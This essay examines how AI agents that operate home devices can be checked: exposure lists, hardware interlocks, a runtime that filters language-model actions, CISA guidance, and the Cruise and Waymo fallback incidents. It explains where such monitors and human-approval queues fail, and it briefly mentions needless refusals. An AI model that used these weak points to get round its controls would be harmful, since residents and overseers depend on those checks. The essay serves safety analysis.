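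Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that the list of exposed devices is meant to keep voice commands from accidentally operating locks and garage doors. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* describes the list as strictly opt-in. But in a forum post, *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood describes finding one of two door locks on the list by default. This is one user's report and may reflect an unusual setup, but it is a good reason to read the list before connecting an agent.

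Home Assistant's approach can fit a particular home better than Google's because the resident knows which plug powers the freezer and can leave it off the list, whereas Google would have to guess. However, the list only permits or forbids a device entirely, so the resident cannot use it to set a limit such as "off for two hours at most". It also protects the freezer only if the resident thinks to exclude it in time.

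### Interlocks that no command can override

Industrial plants use interlocks, devices that make an action physically impossible while some condition holds, so that they do not have to rely on the controller to send only safe commands. Larger plants also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, that works separately from the ordinary controller.

An interlock for the example home's tank could be a float switch wired into the power supply of a valve that a spring closes when the power is cut. When the water lifts the float, the valve closes, whatever commands the agent, the gateway or the resident's phone has sent. The float has to sit at level 2, so somebody still has to calculate the unsafe set, but only once, when they install the float.

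A temperature switch wired around the smart plug could similarly protect the freezer by restoring power whenever the contents reach −12 °C, while the food is still frozen. The switch responds to the actual temperature, so unlike the digital twin, it doesn't need an estimate of how fast the freezer warms. The dispenser could have a mechanical timer that blocks the drum for six hours after every dose, including doses the resident releases by hand.

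The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, is the classic case of what can happen without independent hardware protection. It relied on software alone for protection that earlier machines also built into hardware, and it gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner later reported that an older model, the Therac-20, had a related software fault that hurt nobody because its independent hardware protection stopped the beam.

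Interlocks can fail, for example when a float sticks, so plants test them regularly and often install more than one. Interlocks also protect only against harm that somebody foresaw and that a simple sensor can detect. A switch can't detect whether a person is a burglar or a carer, for example.

Some developers now apply the same separation to language models. Julio's *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation* describes a program tested on a mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum. The program compares each action the model proposes with limits declared for the device. A second layer reacts only to live sensor readings, and neither the model nor the program can override it. The device's own emergency stop keeps working beneath both layers.

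Julio has not published figures on how often the system blocks harmless actions. Another developer replied that a safety check built for a separate project raised an alarm in about 4% of harmless episodes. At 25 episodes a day, that would be about one needless interruption daily. Julio argues that the sensor layer should do better because it can be wrong only when a sensor is wrong, but concedes that dust, glare and reflections cause false readings.

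### Official guidance on language models in industry

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) sets out how operators of power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure should use AI in operational technology, the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

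The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments because they are unreliable: a model can generate plausible but false information, and an operator may act on it.

The guidance allows some AI in equipment and notes that some local controllers already run small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or keep a process in a known safe state. Language models typically run in business systems, much further from the machinery, and use data exported from the plant. CISA recommends pushing data out to the AI system instead of giving that system permanent access to the control network. An agent that only receives exported data can recommend closing a valve but cannot close it. Home MCP instead gives the agent direct access to the devices.

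Where AI controls equipment, CISA recommends that operators keep a human in the loop, remain able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, and set performance thresholds below which the plant switches back. It warns that when AI controls a process directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices them, and that AI may be too slow for some processes. Operators should first test on separate equipment, moving to more realistic hardware as the system matures.

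Human oversight is also the weak part of this plan, as the guidance partly acknowledges. False alarms distract operators and add to their workload, and people who rely on automation may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A plant that plans to return to manual control therefore has to keep its staff in practice.

The guidance is voluntary and includes no experiments to support its conclusion about language models. Its examples are also written for plants with engineers and tested emergency procedures. A home usually has no engineer, which strengthens the case for interlocks that work without supervision.

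### Cruise: a fallback that moved the car

Fallbacks are harder for driverless cars, because the car has to choose one on its own within a second or two. The industry's usual target is a "minimal risk condition", which means only that the car has come to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash, often after pulling over.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

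| Seconds before or after the car hit her | What happened | What the car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h | Had tracked both, without considering that they might collide |
| −0.78 | She entered the car's lane, 6.5 m ahead | Sped up slightly |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 30 km/h | Classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | Chose to pull over |
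| 1.83 | The car moved off, dragging her | Briefly detected her legs but did not identify them |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because she was trapped | Registered a loss of traction |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good, after about 6 m | Had slowed down because of the wheel slip |

The software had several parts of the physical state wrong, most importantly the pedestrian's position. It had lost track of her before the impact and had no record of a person under the car, although a side camera showed her lower legs throughout. It also misclassified the type of collision. According to Cruise's summary of the engineering investigation by the consulting firm Exponent, a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop instead of a pullover. A map error also kept the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane and therefore had no reason to pull over.

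Stopping was the right response to the collision. The harm came from treating the pullover as equally safe, when it was a new movement that relied on the same faulty model of the surroundings. A fallback that shares a model with the main system can fail along with it. The simple controllers in Simplex avoid part of this problem because they are verified separately, but they still need data on where the obstacles are.

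Wheel slip stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. This mismatch between the commanded and actual motion limited the harm, but only after several seconds of dragging.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but it had already begun pulling over. Koopman argues that a car that has hit something should stay where it is until a person has looked, and should not move while the position of anyone nearby is uncertain.

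The first impact is more disputed. Cruise's summary describes it as unavoidable, but Koopman cites Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had begun to brake when she entered its lane. That finding assumes an immediate reaction, which few human drivers could match. Still, the car was outside the unsafe set when she entered the lane, and it entered that set a fraction of a second later, while still accelerating.

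### Waymo: cars that waited for an answer

Cruise had reasons to want its cars out of the way. Koopman notes that they had previously blocked traffic and interfered with emergency crews, and suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged the quick pullover. Waymo's experience two years later shows that waiting can also cause problems.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street or at junctions, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said a few days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its plan before it proceeds. So many requests arrived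 at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood waiting.

By this account, the cars correctly identified the state of the traffic lights but lacked information about the wider situation. A car that meets one broken light can reasonably stop and request guidance, but hundreds of cars doing so at once overwhelm the people responding. Waymo planned to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

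Such a backlog grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. At five requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a person.

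The same problem affects proposals to have a human approve every irreversible action. They work while requests are rare and unrelated, but a storm or power cut can produce many requests at once, just when delay does the most harm. A fallback also has to suit its location. Stopping is usually safe in a parking bay, but it may not be at a junction that a fire engine needs to cross.

### The thin record for language-model agents

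As far as the published accounts show, neither case involved a language-model agent. There is very little public evidence of such agents causing physical damage. Google's warning about undesired behaviour gives no examples, Julio's account describes a developer's own tests, and the robots in RoboHarm handled props in staged trials. None of these sources describes an investigated accident with a known cause, and together they cannot support an estimate of how often agents cause damage.

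The small number of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety, because Home MCP had been open for less than three months by early December 2026, and only to some subscribers in one country. A resident who finds a flooded kitchen may also blame the valve, or never discover that an agent opened it.

Even formal reports can omit the essential fact. US rules required Cruise to report the crash to the federal road-safety regulator after one day, ten days and thirty days. Koopman recounts that the first two reports left out the dragging, which was the failure of the fallback. Anyone relying on them would have concluded that the car braked, stopped and behaved as intended. The third report included the dragging, together with a recall of 950 vehicles.

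Cruise's internal record also classified the crash as minor at first, and staff corrected this nearly two hours later. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day. It did not find that they had meant to mislead anyone. But the firm interviewed only Cruise employees and contractors, and did not review the safety of the cars. Koopman advises assuming that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible.

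An incident report is most useful for showing how a failure happened. One well-documented crash was enough to show that a pullover can be dangerous and to identify the variables the software had wrong. A single report cannot show how common the failure is, because that requires a count of the times nothing went wrong. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is a rare example of such a count, but it does not give a failure rate without the number of cars that stalled.

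Accident records usually omit near misses too. If a dispenser releases two pills and the carer notices the second one in the tray, nobody is hurt and probably nobody files a report, even though the same fault could have poisoned someone. The records also omit harm caused by caution, such as when an agent could not let a carer in.

Platforms could already collect much of this, since Google and Home Assistant both keep a history of device states. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. In a home, that would show whether the agent or the resident opened a valve. The log would also need to include commands the platform refused and some measurement of the result. Otherwise, if the food in a freezer spoiled, the log would show only that the plug went off in the evening and came back on in the morning.
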